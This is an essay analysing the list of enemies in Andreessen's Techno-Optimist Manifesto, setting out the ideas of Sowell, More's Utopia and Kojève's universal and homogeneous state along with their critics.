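# Sowell's Unconstrained Vision, Kojève's World State and More's Utopia as Enemies in Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto

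## What the manifesto says and where the three names appear

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* is an essay by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen in praise of technology, free markets and economic growth. He posted it on 16 October 2023 in his Substack newsletter and on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Near the end, Andreessen lists enemies, and one sentence in the list consists of references to the economist Thomas Sowell, the philosopher Alexandre Kojève and the Tudor statesman Thomas More. The sentence is only sixteen words long, so readers have to work out most of his meaning from the surrounding text.

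*Marc Andreessen*, a biography published by his firm, a16z, credits him with co-creating Mosaic, one of the browsers that made the early web popular, and co-founding Netscape, which AOL later bought for $4.2 billion. He and Ben Horowitz founded a16z in 2009. It invests heavily in cryptocurrency and in AI companies, so he has money at stake in how governments treat both. He also has some influence over government policy. He became an adviser to Donald Trump in 2024, and in 2026 Trump appointed him to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The firm still promotes the manifesto. On 1 January 2026 it reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2026), a podcast from October 2023 in which the two men take listeners' questions about it.

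### The argument

The manifesto reads more like a creed than a policy paper. *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’* (Jones, 2023), published in *Fortune* the same day, puts its length at 5,200 words in 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem's, and counts 113 uses of the phrase "We believe". The manifesto has no footnotes, but it ends with a list of 56 "Patron Saints of Techno-Optimism" whom Andreessen tells the reader to read. The list includes Adam Smith, Ada Lovelace, the physicist Richard Feynman, the Italian Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, a few pseudonymous Twitter accounts and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand.

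Andreessen holds that societies grow or die, and that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. He argues that only technology can sustain growth forever, because populations in rich countries are falling and natural resources are limited. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that free markets are the best way to run a technological economy because the people closest to the buyer have the knowledge that matters, and no central planner can gather it. He calls technology and markets together the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from the philosopher Nick Land, and he wants people to speed it up deliberately. He believes that if intelligence and energy both become abundant, the price of nearly everything will fall towards zero, and the human population can grow to 50 billion or more and spread to other planets.

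Andreessen gives artificial intelligence a large part in this. He calls it a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He concludes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that a death AI would have prevented is "a form of murder". He does not discuss any AI law, treaty or regulator. Jones noticed that regulation comes up only once, in the phrase "regulatory capture", which means companies bending a regulator to their own use. Readers therefore have to infer the manifesto's position on global AI governance from passages about other things, most obviously the list of enemies.

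### How "The Enemy" is built

The list appears in "The Enemy", the thirteenth of the manifesto's fifteen parts. Andreessen begins by saying that the enemies are "not bad people" but bad ideas. He then describes a "mass demoralization campaign" that has run for six decades "against technology and against life", and lists a dozen names it has gone by.

Several of the names come from business: "ESG" (environmental, social and governance criteria for investors), "stakeholder capitalism", "social responsibility" and "risk management". Others are environmental: "sustainability", "de-growth" and "the limits of growth". Two concern technology: "tech ethics" and "trust and safety", the industry's term for policing abuse on online platforms. The remaining three have more to do with what governments might agree on. In debates about AI, "existential risk" means the danger that a technology could wipe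 out humanity or permanently ruin its future. The "Sustainable Development Goals" are targets that United Nations member states adopted in 2015. The "Precautionary Principle" is, roughly, the rule that lack of proof of harm is no reason to delay guarding against it.

Andreessen offers little argument that these twelve belong together, even though a bank's risk officers and de-growth campaigners want very different things. He calls them "zombie ideas" and says that many derive from Communism, which is hard to accept in the case of risk management.

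The disclaimer about bad people is also not very convincing. Andreessen has particular people in mind, even though one can attack an idea without attacking those who hold it. In an interview that the writer James Pethokoukis published as *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, Andreessen blamed the demoralizing on the press, governments, think tanks, nonprofits, activists, politicians, and executives of big companies who may have ulterior motives. He said that he was writing against elite culture because the wider public is mostly happy with technology, and that elites matter because they set policy and can stop progress.

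Twelve statements follow in the manifesto, each of which begins with the words "Our enemy is". In order, and in shortened form, Andreessen gives them as:

1. stagnation;
2. hostility to merit, ambition, striving, achievement and greatness;
3. statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning and socialism;
4. bureaucracy, "vetocracy" (a system in which too many people can block a decision), rule by the old, and blind deference to tradition;
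5. corruption, regulatory capture, monopolies and cartels;
6. institutions that were once vigorous and now block progress in order to stay relevant;
7. the "ivory tower" and the worldview of credentialed experts who practise social engineering and never bear the consequences;
8. control of speech and thought, with George Orwell's *1984* serving as an instruction manual;
9. Sowell's unconstrained vision, Kojève's universal and homogeneous state, and More's Utopia;
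10. the Precautionary Principle;
11. deceleration, de-growth and depopulation;
12. Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man.

Andreessen condemns "existential risk" and the "Sustainable Development Goals" as names for the demoralization campaign but does not list them again as enemies. He includes the Precautionary Principle and de-growth in both places.

Most of the statements are a line or two long, but Andreessen gives the Precautionary Principle a short paragraph. He claims that it would have prevented nearly all progress since the taming of fire and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power, and he calls it "deeply immoral".

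The Last Man gets the most space. Andreessen quotes nearly 200 words about him from Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, without naming the book, and this is the longest quotation in the manifesto. In it, Nietzsche warns of a time when people no longer have the chaos in them needed to "give birth to a dancing star". The Last Man asks what love, creation and longing are, and blinks. He is sure that he has discovered happiness. He lives longer than anyone before him, and he still works, but as a pastime, taking care that it does not hurt him. Nobody becomes rich or poor any more, because both are too much trouble. There is "No shepherd, and one herd!" Everyone wants the same and is the same, and anyone who feels differently goes to the madhouse voluntarily.

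Andreessen's only comment on the Last Man quotation is that the enemy is "that" and that techno-optimists aspire to be "not that". But the quotation adds detail missing from his earlier list of enemies. The Last Man's world is safe, equal and content, with no tyrant, yet Andreessen loathes it because nobody there strives for anything.

After the quotation, Andreessen's tone softens. He writes that people who hold the bad ideas suffer from "ressentiment", Nietzsche's word for a lasting grudge disguised as morality. He wants techno-optimists to explain to them that their fears are groundless and help them out of their misery. He says "the water is warm" and invites everyone to join.

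### The sentence itself

The ninth statement reads in full, "Our enemy is Thomas Sowell's Unconstrained Vision, Alexander Kojeve's Universal and Homogeneous State ..."

Sowell (born 1930) is an American economist and social theorist who described two opposed views of human nature in *A Conflict of Visions* (1987). Kojève (1902–1968) was a Russian-born French philosopher and civil servant, famous for his lectures on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. More (1478–1535) was an English lawyer and Lord Chancellor to Henry VIII, and published *Utopia* in 1516.

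The manifesto spells the philosopher Alexandre Kojève's name "Alexander Kojeve", with an English first name and no accent, on both a16z's website and Substack. Searching the text for the usual spelling may therefore find nothing.

Andreessen explains neither Kojève nor More, and he names each only once. Neither is among the patron saints he recommends to readers in the closing list. He gives at least some context for More, because he uses the word "Utopia" elsewhere. In an earlier section, "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", he says that techno-optimists are not Utopians and describes the unconstrained vision as one of "Utopia, Communism, and Expertise". This closely links Sowell's term with More's title before both appear in the list of enemies.

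The manifesto does not prepare readers for Kojève in this way. It mentions him and his state nowhere else, and the only clues to the meaning are the neighbouring statements about central planners and unaccountable experts. A reasonable guess is that Andreessen means a single planned order that treats everybody alike, but he never confirms it.

Andreessen did not fill the gap in the podcast either. Neither Kojève nor More comes up in the 67 minutes of *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, as transcribed by StationLM (2026). The last listener asked which point Andreessen had expected to be the most controversial. He did not know, but Horowitz, who had read the drafts, had expected trouble over the economics, specifically the defence of free markets and the claim that love "doesn't scale" and so cannot hold an economy together. Neither man seems to have considered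 the three names provocative, and perhaps neither had thought about them much.

### Sowell is an ally

The "unconstrained vision" is Thomas Sowell's name for a way of thinking that he criticises. The manifesto's phrase "Thomas Sowell's Unconstrained Vision" could easily lead a reader who has never heard of him to think that he holds this vision and is one of the enemies.

In the manifesto's section "Not Utopia, But Close Enough", Andreessen writes that techno-optimists hold what Sowell calls the constrained vision, as opposed to the unconstrained one. He takes the constrained vision to mean "taking people as they are", testing ideas against experience and leaving people free to make their own choices. Andreessen also names Sowell as one of the manifesto's 56 patron saints.

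Andreessen's later remarks are consistent with this. He told Pethokoukis that *A Conflict of Visions* was a "great book" and had made the quarrel over progress easy for him to understand. In the podcast that StationLM transcribed, he cites Sowell for the idea that highly verbal intellectuals can talk themselves into ever stranger beliefs because nothing in the real world checks them. He then says he thinks the same thing is happening in AI, meaning among practitioners who make dire predictions about their own technology. So he takes from Sowell both the name of an enemy and an argument against people who warn about AI. CGO's *Trolling the Intelligentsia with Optimism*, a commentary from a research centre in Utah, also picks up the reference and places Andreessen on the side of Sowell's constrained vision.

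In two other entries in his list of enemies, Andreessen also borrows a critic's name for the thing the critic attacked. Orwell wrote *1984* as a warning against thought control, and Andreessen is clearly not calling him a censor. Nietzsche created the Last Man as an object of contempt, and he too is one of the manifesto's patron saints.

Kojève and More do not fit this pattern so neatly. With them the possessive marks authorship, since Kojève put forward the universal and homogeneous state as his own account of where history leads, and More wrote *Utopia*. Andreessen adopts no rival idea from either of them, whereas he adopts Sowell's constrained vision. But an author can describe a society without recommending it, and Andreessen does not say in the manifesto whether Kojève or More wanted theirs.

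## Sowell's two visions, More's Utopia and the charge that the manifesto is itself utopian

Thomas Sowell wrote *A Conflict of Visions* to explain why the same people keep opposing each other on issues that have little to do with one another, such as military spending and drug laws. He argues that they start from different pictures of what human beings are capable of. He calls such a picture a "vision", meaning a hunch about cause and effect that people have before they have a theory. In the preface to the 2006 edition, he adds that he is not trying to settle which vision is right, which he attempts in two other books. Calling one of the visions an "enemy" is therefore Andreessen's choice, though Sowell's sympathies are easy to guess.

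### The two visions

Sowell illustrates the constrained vision with a thought experiment from Adam Smith in 1759. A humane European hears that an earthquake has swallowed China. He expresses his sorrow, reflects on the vanity of human life and sleeps soundly. If he were going to lose his little finger the next day, he would lie awake all night. Smith accepts this and asks what could make such people behave decently. His answers are honour, moral principle and, in his later economics, the pursuit of gain, which leads merchants to serve customers they care nothing about.

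Sowell draws the unconstrained vision mainly from William Godwin, an English radical who published *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* in 1793. Godwin knew that people were selfish, but he blamed circumstances, including the rewards that societies use to manage selfishness. He thought people could learn to put a stranger's greater need above their own and their family's. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, likewise expected that people would one day do by inclination what took them effort in his day.

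Most of the other differences follow from this one. If human nature is fixed, every remedy for war, poverty or crime has a cost, and a good trade-off is the most anyone can hope for. Hence Edmund Burke, the British statesman who attacked the French Revolution, called prudence the first of the virtues. If human nature can improve, problems have solutions, and a solution that will last for centuries may seem to justify a great deal of suffering on the way. Sowell's most alarming example is Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that he would rather have seen "half the earth desolated" than the French Revolution fail. (Jefferson changed his mind as the killing went on.)

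The two traditions also disagree about knowledge. Burke and Hayek thought most useful knowledge is spread among millions of people, in prices, habits and traditions that nobody could fully put into words. Hayek thought the difference in knowledge between the wisest person and the most ignorant was trivial compared with that total. Godwin and Condorcet trusted explicit reasoning, and therefore the people who were best at it. Condorcet held that anything bearing "the imprint of time" deserved distrust more than respect.

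The two visions also disagree about whether to judge a society by its rules or by how people end up. Sowell compares this to a footrace. In the constrained vision, the race is fair if everyone runs under the same rules, even if the same person wins every time. Someone with the unconstrained vision looks at the results and asks whether the losers ever had a chance. The visions define freedom differently too. Hayek took it to mean the absence of coercion by other people, while the philosopher John Dewey took it to mean "the effective power to do specific things", which a poor man may lack even though nobody is stopping him.

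Sowell's formal criterion for distinguishing the two visions is who makes society's decisions, and how. In the constrained vision, many individuals decide for themselves and nobody plans the overall result, whereas in the unconstrained vision, some people decide for everybody by reasoning explicitly about the common good. Sowell does not treat the contrast between trade-offs and solutions as decisive, because a central planning commission can make trade-offs too.

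A reviewer in The New York Review of Books argued that Sowell misread the liberal philosophers he counts as unconstrained. John Rawls, for instance, assumes in his theory of justice that resources are limited and people are not altruists, which are almost exactly Sowell's conditions for a constrained vision. The reviewer seems to be right about Rawls. If so, a low opinion of human nature does not commit anyone to a particular politics or rule out regulation. Sowell himself notes that Smith accepted fire regulations.

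### "Utopia, Communism, and Expertise"

"Expertise" is the one of Andreessen's three labels for the unconstrained vision that comes closest to Sowell. Sowell traces the idea that clever people should guide everyone else from Godwin to the economist Thorstein Veblen, who wanted engineers to run the economy in place of the price system. But the label doesn't distinguish between experts having knowledge and experts governing, and Sowell's constrained thinkers object only to the second. Hayek granted that a well-chosen panel of experts might command the best scientific knowledge available.

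Andreessen's description of communism as unconstrained fits Marxism's political programme, but not Marx's theory of how societies had developed up to then. Sowell classes Marxism as a hybrid of the two visions, because Marx explained the past much as Smith might have. In Marx's account capitalists do not control the economy, since competition forces them to cut prices. Engels wrote that what emerges from the clash of individual wills "is something that no one willed". Marx even spoke of the "greatness and temporary necessity" of capitalist rule, which other socialists simply thought immoral. Only his view of the future was unconstrained. He expected science and technology to push back the limits on production until there was enough to give to each according to need. Sowell counts the Marxist political programme as unconstrained because Marxists wanted planners to start deciding for everyone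 in the present.

Andreessen seems to have added "Utopia" himself. The index of Sowell's book has no entry for Thomas More, and nearly all of Sowell's unconstrained thinkers lived in the eighteenth century or later. Whether More belongs with them depends on what he intended in *Utopia*, which scholars have never agreed on.

### More's island

More wrote *Utopia* in Latin and divided it into two books. In the first, a fictional version of More meets a traveller named Raphael Hythloday in Antwerp. They argue about the state of England, where landlords evict farmers to make room for sheep and judges hang those who then turn to theft. In the second, Hythloday describes the island of Utopia, where he says he lived for five years.

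Utopians have no private property. They exchange houses by lot every ten years, eat in common halls and take what they need from public storehouses without paying. They work six hours a day, which is enough because almost nobody is idle and nobody makes luxuries. They despise gold, so they use it for chamber pots and slaves' chains. Their fifty-four cities share one language, one set of laws and nearly the same layout.

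All this takes a good deal of policing. The lower officials' main duty is to make sure nobody sits idle. Citizens need permission to visit another city, and a letter from the governor that fixes their date of return. Officials treat anyone caught outside the district without this letter as a runaway, and they enslave repeat offenders. Other slaves are prisoners of war, serious criminals, and foreigners condemned to death abroad and bought by the Utopians. Talking politics outside the official assemblies is a capital crime.

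It is easy to see why a venture capitalist would dislike the place. It has no money or private enterprise, and citizens cannot leave town without a pass. Utopians also achieve plenty by wanting little, whereas Andreessen believes that human wants are infinite and that the economy should grow forever to meet them. (They do like some technology, and take up printing eagerly when Hythloday's party tells them about it.)

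But More put warnings throughout the book. The title joins the Greek words for "not" and "place" and puns on *eu-topos*, "good place". Hythloday's name means roughly "peddler of nonsense", and the name of the island's main river means "waterless". Andreessen names *Utopia* as an enemy, but its first book contains the constrained case against communism. The character More objects that nobody will work without the hope of gain, because everyone will rely on the labour of others.

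At the end of *Utopia*, the character More decides that several Utopian customs are absurd, above all living in common without money. He objects that this would do away with the nobility and splendour that most people think a country needs, which is an odd reason to give after Hythloday has spent hours mocking splendour. He then admits that Utopia has many features he would like to see in European cities but does not expect to, without saying which.

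### Blueprint, satire or thought experiment

The German Marxist Karl Kautsky made the most influential case for reading *Utopia* as a serious programme. His *Thomas More and His Utopia* (1888) claimed More as a forerunner of modern socialism. Kautsky argued that More, a London lawyer who dealt with merchants and saw farmers driven off the land, understood what capitalism would do when it had barely begun. In his view, the working class was still too weak to bring socialism about, so More had to imagine a wise king who founded it from above. The Soviet government evidently also saw More as a forerunner, and in 1918 it put his name on an obelisk beside the Kremlin. If Kautsky was right, it is fair for Andreessen to name *Utopia* as an enemy.

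Other readers have found no political programme in *Utopia*. In 1954 the critic and novelist C. S. Lewis read it as a playful work, closer to satire and fiction than to political theory. More's biographer R. W. Chambers argued in 1935 that the Utopians are pagans with only reason to guide them, and that More used their good behaviour to shame Christian Europe. On that reading, asking whether he wanted England to copy them would be a mistake.

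More's later writings count somewhat against Kautsky. In 1532 he wrote that he would rather help burn his own books than let an English translation lead readers astray. Two years later, as a prisoner in the Tower of London, he wrote a dialogue in which a wise old uncle argues, much as a modern defender of markets would, that sharing out all the country's money equally would leave people worse off the next day, because the poor live by working for the rich. But the Reformation had frightened More by then, and the uncle is another character whose views may not be More's, so this is weak evidence for what he thought in 1516.

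The book is best read as a thought experiment. More lets Hythloday work out in detail what might follow if a society abolished property, and he leaves the best objection unanswered. Andreessen can therefore reasonably use "Thomas More's Utopia" to name a kind of society he opposes, though the name is a poor guide to what More wanted. Few readers will be misled, since "utopia" has long meant any perfect planned society.

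### Turning the word on Andreessen

Within a day of the manifesto's appearance, Meyer (2023) called Andreessen a utopian in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, pointing out that he wants technology to drive quality of life into "the stratosphere" while "strenuously denying" that this is utopian. Meyer likes the goal but objects that Andreessen treats risk management and tech ethics as enemies, when they could help a society choose how to reach it. This is a fair point about tone and politics, but Meyer uses "utopian" in its everyday sense, and a person can be wildly hopeful without holding Sowell's unconstrained vision.

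An essay in City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, addresses Sowell directly. The essayist shares the constrained vision and would also welcome a much larger population, but finds both views at odds with Andreessen's picture of technology as a liberating force that spirals upward forever. If people are imperfect, the essayist argues, their tools will do harm as well as good. The essayist's example is the contraceptive pill, which gave women control over their own bodies but also had deep cultural and demographic effects that societies are still struggling with. The example is well chosen because Andreessen himself worries about falling populations.

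N. S. Lyons makes the broadest attack, in The Upheaval's *The Rise of the Right-Wing Progressives*. Lyons argues that the right values hierarchy and the left values equality, while progressives on either side put their faith in the future. By this definition Andreessen is a right-wing progressive, which contradicts his claim to the constrained vision. Lyons reasons that someone who expects everything to improve has no reason to conserve anything, and finds in him none of the prudence or respect for tradition that conservatives associate with Sowell. Lyons also thinks that comfort and dependence on machines produced the Last Man in the first place, and the City Journal essayist agrees. The term "right-wing progressive" has caught on among conservatives, and First Things' *A New Fusionism* proposes an alliance between right-wing progressives and social conservatives. Lyons's portrait fits Andreessen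 less well on government, because it says that right-wing progressives would accept an enlightened authoritarian who delivered more progress, and nothing in the manifesto supports that.

The manifesto has lines on both sides of most of Sowell's questions.

| Sowell's question | Constrained lines | Unconstrained lines |
|---|---|---|
| Must we take people as they are? | Markets "do not require people to be perfect, or even well intentioned" | Techno-optimists believe in "deliberately and systematically transforming ourselves" |
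| Who decides? | The people closest to the buyer, because central planners know nothing | None that puts a planner in charge |
| Trade-offs or solutions? | Change "only happens on the margin" | There is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve |
| How much caution? | Test ideas empirically | Take "leaps into the unknown" |
| What is freedom? | People make their own choices | Freedom "flows from the material abundance" that machines create |

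Some of the evidence in the right-hand column is weaker than it looks. By "transforming ourselves" Andreessen means little more than technical education, practical skills and teamwork. His hopes for a far larger population and a life among the stars are also weak evidence, because Sowell's distinction is mainly about human limits. Godwin and the economist Thomas Malthus, for example, agreed that people need food but disagreed about how they would behave when it ran short.

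The line about material problems is much harder to excuse. Andreessen says it covers problems "created by nature or by technology", so when a technology does harm, the remedy is more technology. A constrained thinker would expect that remedy to do some harm of its own. Andreessen's hope for nearly free goods raises a similar difficulty, because in Sowell's account prices are one of the main things that keep people within society's means. Andreessen could reply that scarcity would only move elsewhere, since wants are infinite, but he does not develop this argument.

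Andreessen's position looks rather like the hybrid vision Sowell finds in Marxism. In Sowell's account, Marx also believed that people had always lived under hard limits, that capitalism had done great things, and that technology would bring an age of plenty. But Marx expected abundance to make the market unnecessary, while Andreessen wants the market to run forever.

### Andreessen's reply

Pethokoukis told Andreessen that some critics say Andreessen himself has the unconstrained vision. Andreessen answered with a phrase from the economist Brad DeLong, "slouching towards utopia", which he also quotes in the manifesto. He said that he wants a better world, not a perfect one. He described people, including technologists, as "deeply flawed", and said that what they build is flawed too. In his view, progress comes through small changes because fallible people have to write the code. He added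 that all new technologies bring risks, and that admitting this is part of not being a utopian.

The last point partly answers the City Journal essayist's objection, and it is more than Andreessen concedes in the manifesto. The rest of the reply fails by Sowell's own account. Godwin did not expect a perfect world either. Sowell explains that Godwin called people "perfectible" in the sense that they could keep improving without ever becoming perfect. Condorcet compared progress to a curve that approaches its limit forever and never touches it. "Better, not perfect" therefore describes the unconstrained vision quite accurately. The phrase "on the margin" does little to set Andreessen's view apart from that vision, because he adds in the manifesto that a lot of change "across a very large margin" can have big results, and a revolution would fit that description.

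DeLong is an awkward ally too. His *Slouching Towards Utopia* (2022) is a history of the years from 1870 to 2010, when technology made humanity richer than earlier generations had dreamed but did not bring utopia. One reason he gives is that people want things from society, such as security and fair treatment, that markets do not supply on their own. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that he does not agree with DeLong on everything, and presumably this is part of what he meant.

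Andreessen could have defended himself better using Sowell's formal test of who decides and how. Supporting markets isn't enough to pass it, because Godwin also favoured private property and free markets, as the free-market foundation FEE notes in a review of Sowell's book. But Godwin wanted each owner to act for the good of humanity, whereas Andreessen expects people to act for themselves and trusts competition to make that useful. He is on Sowell's side about who should run an economy, and the charge of utopianism holds only for what he expects technology to do.

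## Kojève's universal and homogeneous state

Alexandre Kojève thought that history was a long struggle over who recognises whom, and that it would end in a worldwide order of equal citizens, which he called the universal and homogeneous state. He believed that this state, unlike More's imaginary island, was on its way, and he spent the second half of his career working on trade agreements, perhaps to bring it closer.

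### The lecturer and the trade official

Kojève grew up in a wealthy Moscow family and left Russia as a teenager after the revolution. By then, according to First Things' *Masters and Slaves*, he had been jailed for selling soap on the black market and had become a Marxist in his cell. He took a doctorate at Heidelberg and settled in Paris. The crash of 1929 ruined him, as Love (2018) recounts in *The Black Circle*, and he needed work. In 1933 a fellow émigré asked him to take over a Hegel seminar for a year, and he ran it until 1939.

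Few students enrolled, but they included the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, the writer Georges Bataille and the surrealist André Breton. Another student, Raymond Queneau, published the lectures in 1947, and an English translation, *Introduction to the Reading of Hegel*, followed in 1969. Scholars still argue about how much of the book reflects Hegel's views. Hegel's own final state had social ranks and fought wars, so Andreessen is right to attribute the universal and homogeneous state to Kojève.

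After the war Kojève joined the French economics ministry. He helped shape the European Common Market and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty through which governments lowered trade barriers. He died in 1968 while speaking at a Common Market meeting in Brussels.

### How history ends

Animals want food and safety, but Kojève thought that people become human by wanting others to recognise their worth and by risking their lives for it. In his account, history therefore begins with a fight purely for prestige between two people who each demand recognition and refuse to give it. If one kills the other, nobody is left to recognise the winner, so the fight has a lasting result only when one of them values life above honour and gives in. The loser becomes a slave and the winner a master.

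The master wanted recognition from someone whose opinion counted, but he gets it from a person he despises, who has no choice but to give it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alexandre Kojève* presents this as the reason domination can never satisfy those who dominate.

The slave, meanwhile, reshapes nature through his work, while the master only consumes the results. Patrick Riley explains in *Introduction To the Reading of Alexandre Kojève* that for Kojève this work is an education in two senses, because it makes the world fit for people and brings the worker closer to his idea of himself as free.

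Frost (2023), in *Global Governance and Justice*, follows the slave through the later stages. Christianity gives him a new and absolute master in God, who recognises the worth of every person. Capitalism makes capital his master but vastly increases human power over nature. In Napoleon's armies, working people risk their lives as masters once did, but to win equality for everybody. Kojève dated the end of history to 1806, when, according to the blog *The Long View*, Napoleon's victory at Jena ensured that the French Revolution would spread. Kojève knew that many wars were still to come, but he meant that nobody would discover a better political principle than equal recognition and that the remaining task was to spread it everywhere.

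In his essay "Tyranny and Wisdom", Kojève traced the two halves of the name to Alexander the Great and St Paul. "Universal" comes from Alexander, who wanted an empire that ignored ethnic and geographical boundaries. Kojève's final state includes all of humanity, so it has no rivals to fight. St Paul taught that all believers are equal before God, and Kojève applied that equality to life on earth as "homogeneous". Class, race, sex and birth no longer give anybody a privilege, though he made an allowance for "irreducible physiological differences".

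Kojève gave a legal argument for wanting both in a manuscript written in 1943 but not published until 1981. He reasoned that a just judge has no stake in the case, and that the best sign of this is that anyone in the judge's place would rule the same way. No existing court meets that standard, because judges come from the governing group of a particular society at a particular time. In a state with no borders, no governing group and no prospect of further change, the judge could be anyone. This clever argument shows only that worldwide agreement about justice would make judges impartial, and gives no reason to expect such agreement.

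The word "state" is slightly misleading here. Kojève thought that a proper state needs outside enemies and a division between the governing and the governed. The final order has neither, so only administration remains. In the 1943 manuscript he describes a federation that grows until it covers humanity and becomes a "worldwide juridical Union". First Things likewise holds that he did not require a world government, only a class of leaders in many countries who understood their common purpose.

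Kojève did not expect a planned economy either. He thought capitalism had avoided the collapse Marx predicted because it had spread its wealth to workers, and by 1948, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regarded the United States as the economic model for the world after history. He called Henry Ford "the only great authentic Marxist of the twentieth century". People could still earn different salaries for different work, provided that everyone had the same opportunities. Kojève's state is therefore not a larger version of More's island. Andreessen's complaint about unelected experts fits Kojève better, since he expected administrators to run the world and became one himself.

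### What would become of people

Kojève called his state "the supreme ideal of mankind", but he doubted that the people living in it would still be human. In his lectures he defines human beings by the fighting and work through which they change the world they are given, and both stop once everybody is satisfied.

In a footnote to his lectures, Kojève wrote that the disappearance of man was "not a cosmic catastrophe", because wars and bloody revolutions would disappear too, and people would keep art, love, play and whatever else made them happy. In a later edition he added a second note correcting the first. If people really became animals again, he argued, their art and love would be animal as well. They would give concerts "after the fashion of frogs and cicadas" and signal to one another like bees. There would be no philosophy, and no wisdom either, because nobody would understand the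 world or themselves. He then suggested that snobbery might keep the species human, citing Japan, where people had kept up the tea ceremony and Noh theatre, elaborate forms that serve no natural need.

Frost reports that scholars have never agreed whether the second note is serious, ironic or both. The difficulty it raises is real either way, because it follows from Kojève's own definition of a human being.

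### Strauss's reply

Kojève wrote "Tyranny and Wisdom" as a review of *On Tyranny* (1948) by his friend Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher who had moved to the United States. In the book, Strauss interpreted a dialogue by the ancient Greek writer Xenophon in which a tyrant and a poet discuss the advantages and drawbacks of being a tyrant. Kojève used the review to set out his own theory, and Strauss answered in a "Restatement".

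Strauss and Kojève disagreed first about how anyone could know that Kojève was right. Kojève argued that a philosopher who convinces nobody cannot tell himself apart from a madman who thinks he is Napoleon. Convincing a small circle of friends doesn't help much, since they may share his prejudices. He must persuade more and more people until someone puts his ideas into practice, and their historical success then proves him right. Strauss replied that this argument is circular, because historical success can settle the question only if we already know that history has ended. His objection is strong, since any doctrine that conquered the world and silenced its critics would pass Kojève's test for truth.

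Strauss also doubted that people would be content in the final state. Even if everyone ought to be satisfied, many might not be, because people don't always act reasonably. If they were satisfied, Strauss thought, it would be because they had become Nietzsche's Last Man, with nothing great left to do. Those who still had some spirit might revolt without any positive goal. Strauss wrote that such a revolt, though probably doomed, "may be the only action on behalf of man's humanity" still possible.

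Strauss also feared whoever would rule the world state. Few people would become wise, and the wise do not want to rule, so the ruler would probably be an unwise tyrant. Enemies of earlier tyrants could flee abroad, but Strauss's "Universal and Final Tyrant" would govern the whole earth, and the technology that had conquered nature would help him hunt down anyone who thought for himself. Frost compares this with a passage in which the historian Edward Gibbon explains why Roman exiles despaired. Gibbon wrote that an enemy of a modern European king could find refuge across the border, but the Roman empire had made the whole known world "a safe and dreary prison".

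The two fears are better understood as a dilemma, since a world of contented Last Men needs no secret police. Kojève's state either satisfies people and diminishes them, or fails to satisfy them and has to repress them. Strauss thought that natural differences between people would always prevent true homogeneity, so he considered the second danger more realistic.

Kojève had answers to both. A revolt would only restart history, which would then run to the same end. He saw no reason to mourn a world where nobody needed courage on the battlefield and machines did the back-breaking labour, and most people would probably agree. A tyrant would have nothing to do. According to a blog post, *Okay, who's heard of Alexander Kojeve?* (2012), Kojève argued in 1950 that the tyrant becomes an administrator, a cog in a machine made "by automata for automata". The automata are satisfied by sports, art and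 eroticism, and the sick ones get locked up.

That last detail should have worried Kojève more. If somebody decides which dissatisfied people are sick, that person still governs, and Strauss's tyrant still rules under a different title. The detail also closely resembles Nietzsche's line, which Andreessen quotes, about dissenters who go to the madhouse of their own accord.

### Fukuyama's version and Andreessen's pairing

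The American political scientist Francis Fukuyama made Kojève famous with an essay in 1989 and then a book, *The End of History and the Last Man* (1992). He argued that history would end in liberal democracy. This is a large revision of Kojève's world state, because liberal democracies can remain separate countries with their own armies and borders. Fukuyama kept the idea that people want recognition, and held that democracies grant it through equal rights. He also kept the worry about the Last Man, and thought that business would give very ambitious people a fairly harmless outlet.

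Andreessen cannot mean Fukuyama's version when he calls Kojève's state an enemy, since he writes in the manifesto that technologically strong liberal democracies "safeguard liberty and peace". He also shares Fukuyama's view of business, writing that the "ultimate moral defense of markets" is that they divert people who would otherwise "raise armies and start religions" into peaceful work. The argument is sensible but odd for an admirer of Nietzsche, because Strauss's unhappy warriors would hardly feel that starting a company had saved them from the life of the Last Man.

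Andreessen agrees with Strauss in condemning both Kojève's state and the Last Man. Strauss returned to the connection between them late in life. A forum post, *Note on the First Chapter of Leo Strauss' Final Work*, quotes him as saying that Nietzsche had identified the man of the communist world society as the Last Man. But Andreessen does not connect the two enemies, and he names neither Strauss nor Fukuyama in the manifesto, so it is a guess that he drew on Strauss. He is at least as likely to have got the ideas from Fukuyama, whose best-seller has both in its title.

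### Does technology itself lead there?

The Canadian philosopher George Grant (1918–1988) agreed with Strauss that the universal and homogeneous state would be a tyranny, and he blamed technology for bringing it about. If he was right, the technology Andreessen promotes leads to a state he calls an enemy.

Grant discussed the quarrel between Strauss and Kojève in a 1964 essay called *Tyranny and wisdom*, the same title Kojève had used. A year later he published *Lament for a Nation*, an angry book about the fall of the Canadian prime minister John Diefenbaker, who had refused to take American nuclear warheads. Grant took Diefenbaker's fall as proof that Canada could not remain a distinct country beside the United States, which he called the "spearhead" of the universal and homogeneous state. He did not think that the outcome was good just because it was unavoidable. Dunn (2025), in *Arms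 Outstretched in Love to the Further Shore*, traces this view to the French philosopher Simone Weil, who held that the necessary and the good are entirely different. Against Kojève's way of thinking, Grant wrote, "If history is the final court of appeal, force is the final argument," a line Dunn quotes in another essay from 2025.

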